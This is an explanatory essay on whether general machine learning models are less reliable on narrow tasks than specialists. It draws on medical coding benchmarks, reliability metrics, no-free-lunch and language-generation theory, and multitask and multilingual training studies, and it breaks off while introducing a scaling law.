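# Is there a reliability cost to generality in machine learning systems?

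## What generality, specialisation and reliability mean

Some machine learning systems perform one task, such as flagging suspect card payments. Others are general models, which are trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks without retraining. The best-known are the large language models behind chatbots. People use the same model to write software, translate letters and ask medical questions. An organisation that wants to automate one narrow job can use a general model or a specialist, meaning a system built or adapted for that task or field.

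Many people suspect that a model able to do many tasks does each one less reliably than a system built for that task. If so, there is a safety reason to prefer narrower systems where errors have serious consequences. Testing this requires clear definitions, because "general", "specialised" and "reliable" each have several meanings, and the answer can depend on which ones are used.

### One task and the systems that attempt it

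Hospitals keep much of their patient information in free text, which is hard to search or count. One remedy is to link phrases in the notes to entries in a medical terminology. *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge* (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to do this for discharge notes from a Boston hospital. SNOMED CT is a terminology that gives each disease, procedure and body part a numerical code, and the edition used in the competition had 364,901 active concepts. In the sentence "CT head revealed no internal hemorrhage", a system should mark "CT head" and attach the code for computed tomography of the head.

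The organisers scored entries by intersection over union (IoU). For each concept, IoU is the number of characters that both the system and the human annotators linked to it, divided by the number that either linked to it. A system that marks only "CT" in "CT head" gets 2 characters of 7, or 0.29. The final score is the average over concepts. The annotators agreed with each other only to about 0.85 on a closely related measure, so a perfect score is out of reach. The best entry scored 0.42 and the median entry 0.26.

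Of the top three entries, one was a dictionary, one used small language models that classify text, and one used models that generate text. Other researchers have since tried large general models on the same kind of notes, so the task gives a fair sample of the ways a system can be narrow.

### Four kinds of narrowness

The most straightforward specialist is a task-only model, built from the task's own data. The competition's winner, KIRI, is close to this. Its team compiled a dictionary of phrases and their codes from the 204 annotated training notes, expanded it with outside resources, and wrote a program that looks phrases up. KIRI can do nothing else, and it cannot output a code that does not exist.

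Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on data for a particular task or field. The runner-up, SNOBERT, fine-tuned two copies of BERT, an older language model, so that one found the phrases and the other chose the concepts. A fine-tuned model keeps much of what it learned in its earlier, broader training, so it is a specialist only by adaptation. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) tested two general models on the related job of assigning ICD codes, the classification behind most medical billing. With prompting alone, the models did far worse than purpose-built coders, and fine-tuning on pairs of notes and codes brought the main improvement. Part of that gain came from better formatting, because the prompted models often broke the required output format.

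Fine-tuning also shows that narrowness is relative. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model made from Google's general model Gemma-4-31B-IT. The team first trained a separate specialist for each of four kinds of medical task, because training for one kind tended to lower scores on another. They then trained a single "student" model to imitate all four. The student is a specialist compared with Gemma, but a generalist compared with the four models it imitates.

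A third route is to leave the general model unchanged and build a product around it, with instructions, checks and often retrieval, in which software looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Several clinical question-answering tools sold to doctors work this way. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, built a simple version for SNOMED CT. The general model picks phrases out of the note, a search index returns the five concepts with the most similar names, and the model chooses among them. All the specialisation is in the surrounding software, so the builder could quickly swap in another model.

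Finally, an operator can take a general model and restrict its scope, meaning the inputs, tasks and actions that the deployed system may handle. A hospital might let the model read one note at a time and propose codes, without web access or permission to change the record. The model's knowledge stays the same, but El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, would still count this as a specialised system. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks, so by their definition a model with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers only one service. They acknowledge that tasks are hard to count. When a language model translates posts on a social network, its task could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and the choice affects how general the model looks.

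Real deployments combine these routes. For example, a hospital could fine-tune a model, add retrieval and then restrict it. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because they address different problems. If training on many tasks damages performance on each, a model trained only on one task avoids that damage. Restricting a general model does not undo the damage, but it limits what a bad output can do.

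### What a "generality tax" would be

The phrase "generality tax" stands here for the reliability that a general model loses on a narrow task compared with a specialist, under a stated basis of comparison. It is an informal label, and no standard test measures it. The nearest formal proposal appears in a survey of AI agents, *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), under the name Generalizability Cost:

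GC = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − Gᵢ)

n is the number of tasks, Sᵢ is an agent's accuracy on task i when trained only on that task, and Gᵢ is its accuracy on task i when trained on all n tasks. In the survey's invented example, a booking agent gets 95% of airline reservations right when trained on them alone, but 80% when also trained on hotels, restaurants and events, a drop of 15 percentage points. The measure covers only accuracy, and because it is an average, gains on some tasks can offset a large loss on another.

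Related terms are used just as loosely. *Towards Graph Foundation Models* (2024) uses "specialization tax" for the opposite loss, the general ability that a model loses when someone specialises it. The "intrinsic costs" that *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) attributes to generality are energy, memory, delay and dependence on central infrastructure. Those may be good reasons to buy a smaller model, but they have no direct bearing on whether its answers are reliable.

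The basis of comparison matters more than whether a model is labelled general or specialised, because the same model can look more reliable than its rival on one basis and less reliable on another. A matched comparison holds size, data or compute equal between the general and the specialised model. An available-systems comparison uses the best general and the best specialised system that a user could obtain, whatever their size or cost.

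Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, ran both. They trained Qwen2.5 models, a family of general models from the Chinese company Alibaba, further on German medical text. A separate language model then judged pairs of answers to 216 medical prompts, and the researchers turned its verdicts into a score on which 0.5 amounts to a draw. Against their own unadapted versions, the adapted Qwen2.5 models levelled off between 0.61 and 0.70, so specialising helped. Against the unadapted model of the next size up, the adapted 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.26 to 0.46, which is a big improvement and still a loss. A reader of the first result would conclude that generality has a cost in German medicine. A reader of the second would buy the larger general model, if the hardware allowed. Doll and colleagues call the second comparison "deployment-oriented"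 and warn against reading it as a measure of what adaptation does. (No clinician checked the judge's verdicts, and the early gains were largely a matter of style.)

Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) shows the same reversal across a range of tasks. MedGemma 1.5 4B is a medical model with the same architecture as the general model Gemma 3 4B, so the two are nearly matched. Gemini 3.0 Pro is a much larger general model.

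| Task and measure | MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | Gemma 3 4B (general, same size) | Gemini 3.0 Pro (general, large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about hospital notes, accuracy | 80.4 | 78.0 | 95.0 |
| Extracting results from synthetic lab reports, F1 | 64 | 41 | 81 |
| Locating anatomy on chest X-rays, IoU | 38.0 | 5.7 | 39.1 |
| Classifying MRI scans, accuracy | 64.7 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| Describing pathology slides, overlap with the real report | 49.4 | 2.3 | 12.2 |

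MedGemma, the medical model, beats Gemma, its general counterpart, in every row. It loses to Gemini clearly in the first two rows and narrowly in the third, but wins the last two, with a large lead on the pathology slides. Google had trained MedGemma on other examples from the same collection as the test in every row except the first, the questions about hospital notes, where its lead over Gemma is 2.4 points. A good part of the apparent penalty for generality may therefore reflect MedGemma's training on data similar to the test. The pathology score in particular measures shared wording, and MedGemma will have learned the reports' usual style from training on some 336,000 slides with their reports.

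The models in pairs like these are the same size, but the specialist has had more training. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) comes closer to a strict match by giving general and specialised versions of a model the same budget for further training, then comparing them on professional exams. The specialised versions did better in all three fields at the larger sizes, though the researchers note that they had few data points.

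The SNOMED CT task also has a pair of conflicting results. Born and colleagues compared KIRI with three general models, all since superseded. KIRI reached an IoU of 50.5%, and the best general set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 with retrieval, reached 14.6%. That 36-point gap is not robust. On F1, a score that balances missed phrases against false ones, Claude Opus 4.6 without retrieval was only about 16 points behind KIRI. KIRI had also learned from 204 notes annotated in the same way as the test notes, while the general models saw no such examples and had to guess which phrases the annotators would mark. The researchers also have a conflict of interest, because they work for a company that sells a rival coding system, and that company's software produced many of the reference answers. They acknowledge that these answers favour their own product, whose scores they grey out, but the answers could also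 distort the ranking of the other systems.

*A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, by contrast, found that large general models scored higher than a medical one. It tested four models in the same retrieval pipeline on 220 Thai outpatient documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an IoU of 39.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 34.4%, while the medical model MedGemma scored 29.9%. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Born and colleagues, because the notes, the language and the answer key all differ. The most plausible reason for the opposite result is the choice of specialist model, since KIRI's team built it for this exact job, while Google built MedGemma for medicine in general.

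Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, help connect these results by plotting accuracy against generality as a set of curves, one for each level of hidden complexity in the system. Along any one curve, more breadth means less accuracy. A builder who spends more on size, data and compute moves to a higher curve and can gain both accuracy and breadth. In the paper's example, BloombergGPT, a model trained largely on financial text, beat the general model GPT-3 at financial tasks, and then GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT at the same tasks while remaining general. Hasan and colleagues assumed the formula behind the curves and did not fit it to data, so the curves illustrate the distinction but are not evidence about the slope. The distinction is still the right one, because a matched comparison concerns movement along one curve, while a buyer choosing among available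 systems is usually choosing between curves.

### Reliability beyond accuracy

The scores so far have all been averages of correctness, but reliability engineers define reliability more specifically, as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that this definition needs an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions, and that AI agents, which act through software tools over many steps, have none of the three. Narrow tasks come closer to meeting these requirements. A hospital can specify which notes it will feed to a coding system and what counts as a wrong code, whatever kind of model it uses. Rabanser and colleagues propose working measures instead, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear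 power and similar industries, and report that reliability lagged behind accuracy across 15 models. Most of these measures apply equally well to single-step tasks.

Accuracy is not enough to describe reliability, because two hypothetical coding models that each get 90% of inputs right can fail in different ways. The fixed-failure model always fails on the same tenth of inputs and always succeeds on the rest. The random-failure model has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any input each time it runs, independently of other runs. A benchmark that runs every input once cannot distinguish them.

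*Consistency* is the tendency to get the same result when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues measure several sorts, including whether an agent takes the same steps and spends the same amount of computing. The one that matters most here is outcome consistency. If a system succeeds on input t with probability pₜ, the variance of its outcome is pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is largest, at 0.25, when success is a coin toss. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives 1 − 4pₜ(1 − pₜ), which simplifies to (2pₜ − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average over all T inputs:

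C = (1/T) × Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

For the fixed-failure model, pₜ is either 1 or 0, and both give a C of 1, so always being wrong counts as perfectly consistent. For the random-failure model, pₜ is 0.9 everywhere, and C is 0.8², or 0.64. In practice a tester has to estimate pₜ from a few runs, which makes erratic systems look more consistent than they are. With five runs per input, the random-failure model would score about 0.71 on average.

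| Over five runs of the same input | Fixed-failure model | Random-failure model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency (true value) | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chance that all five runs succeed | 90% | 59% |
| Chance that most of the five succeed | 90% | 99.1% |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. The two models will seem like very different products to anyone who needs the system to work every time, for instance on a form it processes daily.

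Which pattern is better is less obvious. Rabanser and colleagues favour the fixed-failure pattern, since engineers can find the bad inputs and put guards around them. That works if the bad inputs have something recognisable in common. In the tests by Born and colleagues, they partly did. The phrases that most often led to made-up codes were short abbreviations for blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW, and mostly the same ones caused errors in every model. A lookup table could handle those. But the last row of the table shows an advantage of random failures. If failures are random and independent, running the model five times and taking the majority answer removes nearly all of them, whereas repetition doesn't help the fixed-failure model. And if the tenth of cases that model always gets wrong are the patients with rare diseases, the same people are affected every time.

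*Robustness* is stability when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones, with the result capped at 1. They apply this measure to three kinds of change: faults in the tools an agent relies on, harmless changes of format, and rewordings of the instructions. Distribution shift is a broader problem, in which the inputs a model meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. The SNOMED CT competition included a mild shift, because 1,288 concepts appeared only in the test notes. The winning systems scored about half as well on these as on familiar concepts, with KIRI falling from 0.53 to 0.27 and SNOBERT from 0.52 to 0.24. KIRI, a dictionary and the least general of the three winners, held up slightly better than the two built on language models, so broad training does not guarantee robustness.

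*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a coding system attaches a confidence of 0.8 to a batch of codes, about 80% of them should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Group k holds nₖ of the N predictions, with accuracy aₖ and average confidence cₖ. Suppose a system codes 1,000 phrases. On 600 of them its confidence is 0.95 and it gets 570 right, so its accuracy is also 0.95 and the gap is zero. On the other 400 its confidence is 0.85 but it gets only 300 right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.04, where zero is a perfect score.

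A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which codes to check by hand. That decision requires *discrimination*, which is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the proportion of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

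The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, although Rabanser and colleagues subtract both it and the ECE from 1 so that higher numbers always mean more reliable. The model that attaches 0.9 to everything gets 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. The fixed-failure model could in principle score zero by attaching 1 to the inputs it handles and 0 to the rest. For the random-failure model, 0.09 is the best score that any forecast made before the run can achieve, because nothing about the input distinguishes a good run from a bad one. A better forecast would require seeing the finished answer.

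*Severity* is how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues list rules that an agent must not break, weight each breach at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and average over the tasks where a breach occurred. This separates the seriousness of breaches from their frequency. They also leave the result out of their overall reliability score, arguing that an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is a tail failure, meaning a rare failure or one on rare inputs that an average score hides. It may matter more to a hospital than several points of accuracy.

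The coding task shows that a raw error rate can be a poor guide to how serious the errors are. In Born and colleagues' tests without retrieval, between 11% and 19% of the general models' codes did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED CT. Every real code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and in most set-ups more than 99% of the nonexistent codes had the wrong one, so a few lines of software would catch them. A real code for the wrong condition would pass that check and enter the record. Retrieval almost eliminated the invented codes, but it is hard to say that it made the system using Claude Opus 4.6 more reliable. The share of annotated phrases that the system found and coded correctly fell from 55% to 25%, and the share of its codes that matched the answer key fell from 68% to 20%. Nearly all the mismatches were real codes, which a check digit cannot detect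 as errors.

### The argument for narrower systems

With these terms in place, the case for a reliability cost to generality, and for acting on it, runs as follows.

1. Sharing one model between many tasks costs each task something.
2. General models in use are therefore less reliable on narrow tasks than specialists.
3. Developers and users cannot cheaply remove the loss.
4. Narrower deployment avoids the loss without adding a greater risk.

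Conclusion: safety favours narrower deployment.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Premise 1 compares systems that differ only in breadth, while premise 2 compares the systems people can actually get, where the general model is often far larger and has had far more spent on it. Premise 1 could therefore be true and premise 2 false, as with the German medical model that beat the model it was built from but lost to a bigger generalist. Premise 2 could also be true for reasons unrelated to sharing, for example because specialists were trained on data that resembles the test.

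The conclusion does not depend on the argument, either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reach a similar one partly from security and from the difficulty of specifying what a general system should do, and those reasons would still apply if sharing caused no loss of reliability. "Narrower deployment" is also ambiguous. A hospital that restricts a general model to proposing codes has narrowed its use, but the model is as general as before and still has any loss that sharing caused.

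## Theoretical arguments that breadth must cost something

Premise 1 is that sharing one model between many tasks reduces its performance on each, and some researchers treat this as close to a mathematical fact. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is very unlikely to beat a protein specialist at proteins. The paper bases this on the no-free-lunch theorems, the limits of finite resources, and negative transfer, in which training on other tasks worsens performance on a given task. Of these arguments, the theorems support the conclusion least, although they sound the most rigorous.

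### No free lunch

David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, on machine learning, in 1996. He and William Macready published a related set on search in 1997. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates their shared result that all algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For learning, performance means accuracy on examples outside the training set, and with yes-or-no labels every algorithm averages 50%.

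Suppose there are four clinical notes, each labeled by whether it mentions diabetes, and an algorithm has seen the labels of two. The labels of the other two could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If all four combinations are equally likely, any pair of guesses is fully right in one case, half right in two and fully wrong in one, for an average accuracy of 50%. The first two labels don't help the algorithm because, under this assumption, the labels are unrelated.

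*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem with a chart on which a general-purpose classifier does moderately well on every kind of data. All classifiers have the same total area under their curves, so one that does better somewhere must do worse elsewhere. But the chart's horizontal axis covers every possible problem, and nearly all of those are noise, so one algorithm could beat another on every task that anyone cares about and do worse only on the noise. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose classifier must be less reliable on real tasks. It doesn't give specialised algorithms an advantage either, since one designed for hospital notes has the same 50% average as one designed for everything.

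So the theorem's practical importance depends on whether real problems resemble a random draw from all possible ones. For the search version, Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that equal performance across a set of equally likely problems requires the set to stay the same however the values are reshuffled among the inputs. They argue that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to have this property.

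Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the corresponding case for learning. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost all random labellings are incompressible, but the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by a wide margin. They also took tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, although nothing in the tables resembles a picture. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems tend to be simple in ways that many of them share, and that neural networks are also biased towards simple solutions.

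Wolpert reasonably replies to such arguments that showing real problems to be non-uniform isn't enough by itself to determine which algorithm to use. That choice depends on how well the algorithm is aligned with the problems it will meet. Goldblum and colleagues do offer evidence of alignment, since they test the models as well as the data, but it is evidence about datasets people have collected and not a theorem. Alignment could favour either a specialist or a general model. A team that knows discharge notes well can build the right assumptions into a specialist, while a general model can learn useful structure from data the team never thought to include.

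Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite resources has almost none for each task if it divides them among infinitely many. This is an argument against a machine that can do literally anything. But general models in use face a limited range of overlapping tasks, and effort on one can help with another, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept for tasks with shared structure. For these models, the argument depends on how much the tasks overlap and how much capacity the model has, and the theorems don't cover either.

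### Valid output and breadth in language generation

Another body of theory does prove a conflict between breadth and error, but it uses "breadth" in a different sense. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced the model, which *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes and extends. In this model, a language is an infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements of some kind. An adversary picks a target language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order. After each one, the generator must output a new string, without being told whether it was valid. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it outputs belongs to the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds for every countable list, meaning one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This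 was surprising because identifying the target is impossible for most lists of interest.

Their algorithm achieves this by being cautious, and an invented example shows how caution can reduce breadth. Suppose one candidate language contains all the positive whole numbers, and the others are L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, where Lₙ contains every even number but only the odd numbers up to n. A generator that outputs only unseen even numbers never makes an error, but if the target is the set of all positive whole numbers, it misses every odd number that the adversary has yet to reveal. A less cautious generator that has seen the numbers up to 99 might output 101. That would be an error if the target were L₉₉, which the examples so far don't rule out. More examples don't help, because whatever the largest odd number seen, one of the candidates contains no odd number above it.

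Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether any generator can avoid both problems when its examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. As the training sample grows, *consistency* requires the probability that the generator can output anything invalid to fall to zero, and *breadth* requires the probability that it can output every unseen valid string to rise to one. They proved that no generator that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can have both, for any list of possible targets on which identifying the true one is impossible. If such a generator existed, one could identify the target by checking which strings it was able to produce, which contradicts the assumption. Even a generator that is allowed to miss finitely many valid strings cannot avoid all errors if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

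The result does not hold for lists on which the target can be identified. Negative examples, meaning strings labelled as invalid, also make consistency and breadth compatible, and they do so for every countable list. In the number example, learning that 101 is invalid would immediately rule out the language of all whole numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for the human feedback that developers use after a model's initial training.

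Later work measures how much breadth a valid generator can keep. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that for every countable list, a generator can eventually produce only valid strings and still cover at least half of the target, counting along a fixed ordering of its strings. No better guarantee is possible, because the adversary can always output about half the strings first. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the generator keep making errors indefinitely at a limited rate. For countable lists, this does not raise the guaranteed coverage, because one half is already achievable with finitely many errors. They also construct uncountable collections for which no algorithm can get below a certain error rate or above a certain coverage.

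The result in this literature closest to a penalty for generality comes from Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*. They require good coverage in every large region of the target, so that a generator can't make up for neglecting one topic by covering another thoroughly. If the strings lie along a line, a single generator can do as well as possible for every candidate target at once. If they lie in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations inside language models, being best for one target can force a generator to do worse on another. But the candidates are rival hypotheses about a single unknown target, so the generator never has to serve all of them. The trade-off also affects only coverage, since every generator in the comparison eventually stops making errors.

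The same caution applies to all these results, because "breadth" in them means coverage of one language's valid strings, not the number of tasks. A model that only writes discharge summaries faces the trade-off if its users want the full variety of good summaries, while a model with a thousand tasks could avoid it by giving one safe answer to each. The trade-off doesn't arise for SNOMED CT codes, because the valid ones form a finite published list.

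A related result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarise, does concern error rates. Under certain assumptions about the facts and the training data,

hallucination rate ≥ R − M − 1/√n

R is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, M is the model's miscalibration, and n is the number of training examples. If 20% of the facts appear only once, n is 10,000 and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 19% of what it generates will be false. Calibration here concerns the probabilities the model gives to whole strings, not the confidence it expresses to users. The formula doesn't include the number of tasks. Broad training data may contain a larger share of one-off facts than a specialist's data, but not necessarily, since a hospital's records also contain many, such as facts about rare diseases.

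### When a generalist matches every specialist

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, reaches a conclusion almost opposite to premise 1. The theory treats a model as a way of sorting states of the world into groups. If the model puts two states in the same group, it responds to them identically. Its lowest achievable loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, then splits into two parts:

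loss = unavoidable loss + average over contexts of Σₓ πₓ JSₓ

The unavoidable part is the uncertainty that remains even when the true state is known. The second part is the excess loss, where πₓ is the probability of group x and JSₓ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the correct predictions for the group's members differ. The excess is zero exactly when the model merges only states with the same correct predictions in its training contexts.

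When a general model is trained on an equal mixture of tasks, the excess of a given grouping on the mixture is the average of its excesses on the separate tasks. No excess can be negative, so if the average is zero, every excess is zero, and the general model matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. A specialist can merge states that don't need to be distinguished for its own task, but it will then do worse than the general model on any task that depends on the distinction.

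In a simplified medical example, a patient has bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or no pneumonia, each with probability one third. One task is to say whether the patient has pneumonia. The other is to say whether the patient needs an antibiotic, and in this example only patients with bacterial pneumonia do.

| Model | States merged | Excess loss on pneumonia task (bits) | Excess loss on antibiotic task (bits) |
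|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | None | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumonia specialist | Bacterial and viral | 0 | 0.67 |
| Antibiotic specialist | Viral and none | 0.67 | 0 |

The 0.67 arises because the pneumonia specialist can't distinguish bacterial from viral cases. For these cases, which make up two thirds of patients, its best prediction about antibiotics is 50%, which adds one bit of loss per patient.

The example also shows how generality could reduce performance. If each model has room for only two groups, each specialist still does its own task perfectly, but a generalist needs three groups and has to merge two of them. The best it can do is copy one of the specialists, which loses an average of 0.33 bits across the two tasks. The generalist is therefore worse when the comparison holds the size of each model equal. If the comparison holds total size equal instead, the generalist has the advantage,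 because it can do both tasks with three groups, while the two specialists need four between them.

Dalla Riva's theorem concerns which distinctions a model preserves, and Dalla Riva says explicitly that it is not a claim about honesty or calibration. The experiments use very small language models, trained on texts such as translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. They check the loss formula and show, for instance, that models trained on English, French and German predict Italian and Finnish less well. They don't compare a generalist with specialists, so that part of the theory has mathematical support but no experimental test.

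### Shared representations and limited data

The strongest theoretical reason to expect sharing representations across tasks to help is that data for any one task are often scarce. Dalla Riva credits Jonathan Baxter (2000) and Andreas Maurer and colleagues (2016) with showing that shared representations reduce the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance (its sample complexity).

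A rough count of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, illustrates the idea. Suppose each of 50 tasks needs a 10,000-parameter representation, which turns raw text into useful features, plus 100 parameters of its own. A specialist trained from scratch must estimate all 10,100 from one task's examples. If all 50 tasks can use the same representation, it can be estimated from their combined data, so each task has to supply only enough data for about 300 parameters, its own 100 plus a fiftieth of the shared 10,000.

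This advantage depends on the tasks being able to share a representation, and it matters less as data for the narrow task become plentiful. It is also an advantage over specialists trained from scratch. A specialist fine-tuned from a general model inherits the shared representation and needs its own data mainly to adapt to the task, so the argument gives little reason to expect the general model to do better.

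### What theory leaves to measurement

Dalla Riva's generalist can represent every distinction it needs, learns all of them and uses them fully. Real models can fall short in each of these respects, and the theorems don't quantify the shortfall.

A larger model can hold more distinctions, but broader training data also gives it more distinctions to hold. Dalla Riva therefore treats whether a given model has enough capacity as an empirical question that can't be answered from its parameter count.

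Even a model with enough capacity may fail to learn what it needs. Training adjusts shared parameters in response to errors on every task, and an adjustment that helps one task can worsen performance on another. Goldfeder and colleagues list these conflicts, along with competition for capacity, as causes of negative transfer. A trained model may also preserve a distinction but fail to use it when answering. Longer written reasoning can reduce such failures, according to Dalla Riva, but no prompt can recover a distinction that the model has not preserved.

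When data is limited, pooling tasks gives the shared parts of a model more examples, but a niche task may make up only a small share of the training mixture. Dalla Riva analyses a simplified stand-in for real training, in which a model incurs a penalty, β, for each bit of complexity in how it groups cases, and keeps a distinction only if the predictive gain exceeds the penalty. In the pneumonia example, separating bacterial from viral cases improves prediction by one bit on antibiotic questions and not at all on the others. A specialist trained only on antibiotic questions would separate them for any β below 1. If those questions were 1% of a general model's training mixture, the average gain would be 0.01 bits, so the model would merge the two conditions for any β above 0.01. Few people would notice the small rise in its average loss, but its advice on antibiotics would be no better than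 chance for every pneumonia patient.

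## What tasks lose and gain by sharing one model

To find out whether real models pay for their breadth, researchers train one model on several tasks together and others on each task alone, then compare the results. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, measure negative transfer as a gap in error on the task of interest:

negative transfer gap = error after training with the other data − error after training without it

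A positive gap means the other data hurt performance on the task, and a negative gap means they helped. The gap is measured separately for each task, so a gain on one task can't hide a loss on another.

A task can have a positive gap in one set of tasks and a negative gap in another. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, fine-tuned the language model T5 on two standard collections of language tasks. Joint training lowered the average score on one collection, GLUE, from 78.1 to 76.2, and raised it on the other, DecaNLP, from 53.4 to 59.0. Both collections include MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 78.2% when it shared a model with the GLUE tasks, but rose from 80.4% to 81.2% with the DecaNLP tasks. (These figures are for models with a separate output layer for each task.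 With everything shared, the DecaNLP gain on MNLI disappeared.)

### Why sharing hurts or helps

One reason tasks can lose by sharing a model is its limited capacity. Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, isolated this effect by training 86-million-parameter models that read text as images on 4, 8 or 16 languages, with the same amount of text per language. Going from 4 languages to 16 lowered scores for the original four on all five benchmarks. A 307-million-parameter model trained on the same 16 languages recovered the loss and beat all the smaller models. On the English benchmark, the small 16-language model scored 73.3 and the large one 79.6. A small English-only model, trained on four times as much English, scored 78.7.

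*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, in principle, the space in which a model represents meanings need only grow with the logarithm of the number of languages. It also finds that trained models do get worse as languages are added, so they evidently don't use their capacity that efficiently.

Tasks can also pull the shared parameters in different directions. A task's gradient, g, is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and training takes small steps the opposite way. If tasks A and B share parameters and a joint step has size η, the loss on A changes by approximately

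−η (g_A · g_A + g_A · g_B)

The first product is the progress A would make alone. The second is the effect of B, which works against A whenever g_A · g_B < 0, meaning the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. A's loss rises only if the second product is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, which depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. If g_A is (1, 0) and g_B is (−0.5, 1), the inner product is −0.5, so A still improves, but half as fast as it would alone. If g_B points the same way but is four times as long, at (−2, 4), the inner product is −2 and A gets worse.

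Unequal data can produce the same kind of imbalance, since a task with far more examples contributes far more to the updates. A larger task can also leave less room in the training data for the others. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, separated this displacement from interference by training 1.1-billion-parameter models on 30 languages. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English beyond about 40% worsened the loss on the other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, it could reach 60% of the mixture without harming them, so the harm in the first case came from the loss of text in those languages.

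The benefits that theory predicts from shared features and pooled data also appear in practice. In *ÜberWeb*'s experiments with pairs of languages (DatologyAI team, 2026), improving the quality of the English text raised scores in 12 of 13 other languages, by a relative 3.9% on average. Improving the other language's text raised English scores by 1.2%.

### The price of adding languages

The largest controlled study of sharing also uses languages, which are convenient as tasks because they are easy to count. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, report 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, covering more than 400 training languages and 48 test languages. To measure the effect of sharing, they trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and fitted this law to the loss on each language:

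L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens in the language being tested. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The next term is the loss due to limited size, and the last is the loss due to limited data. A, B and the exponents are fitted constants.

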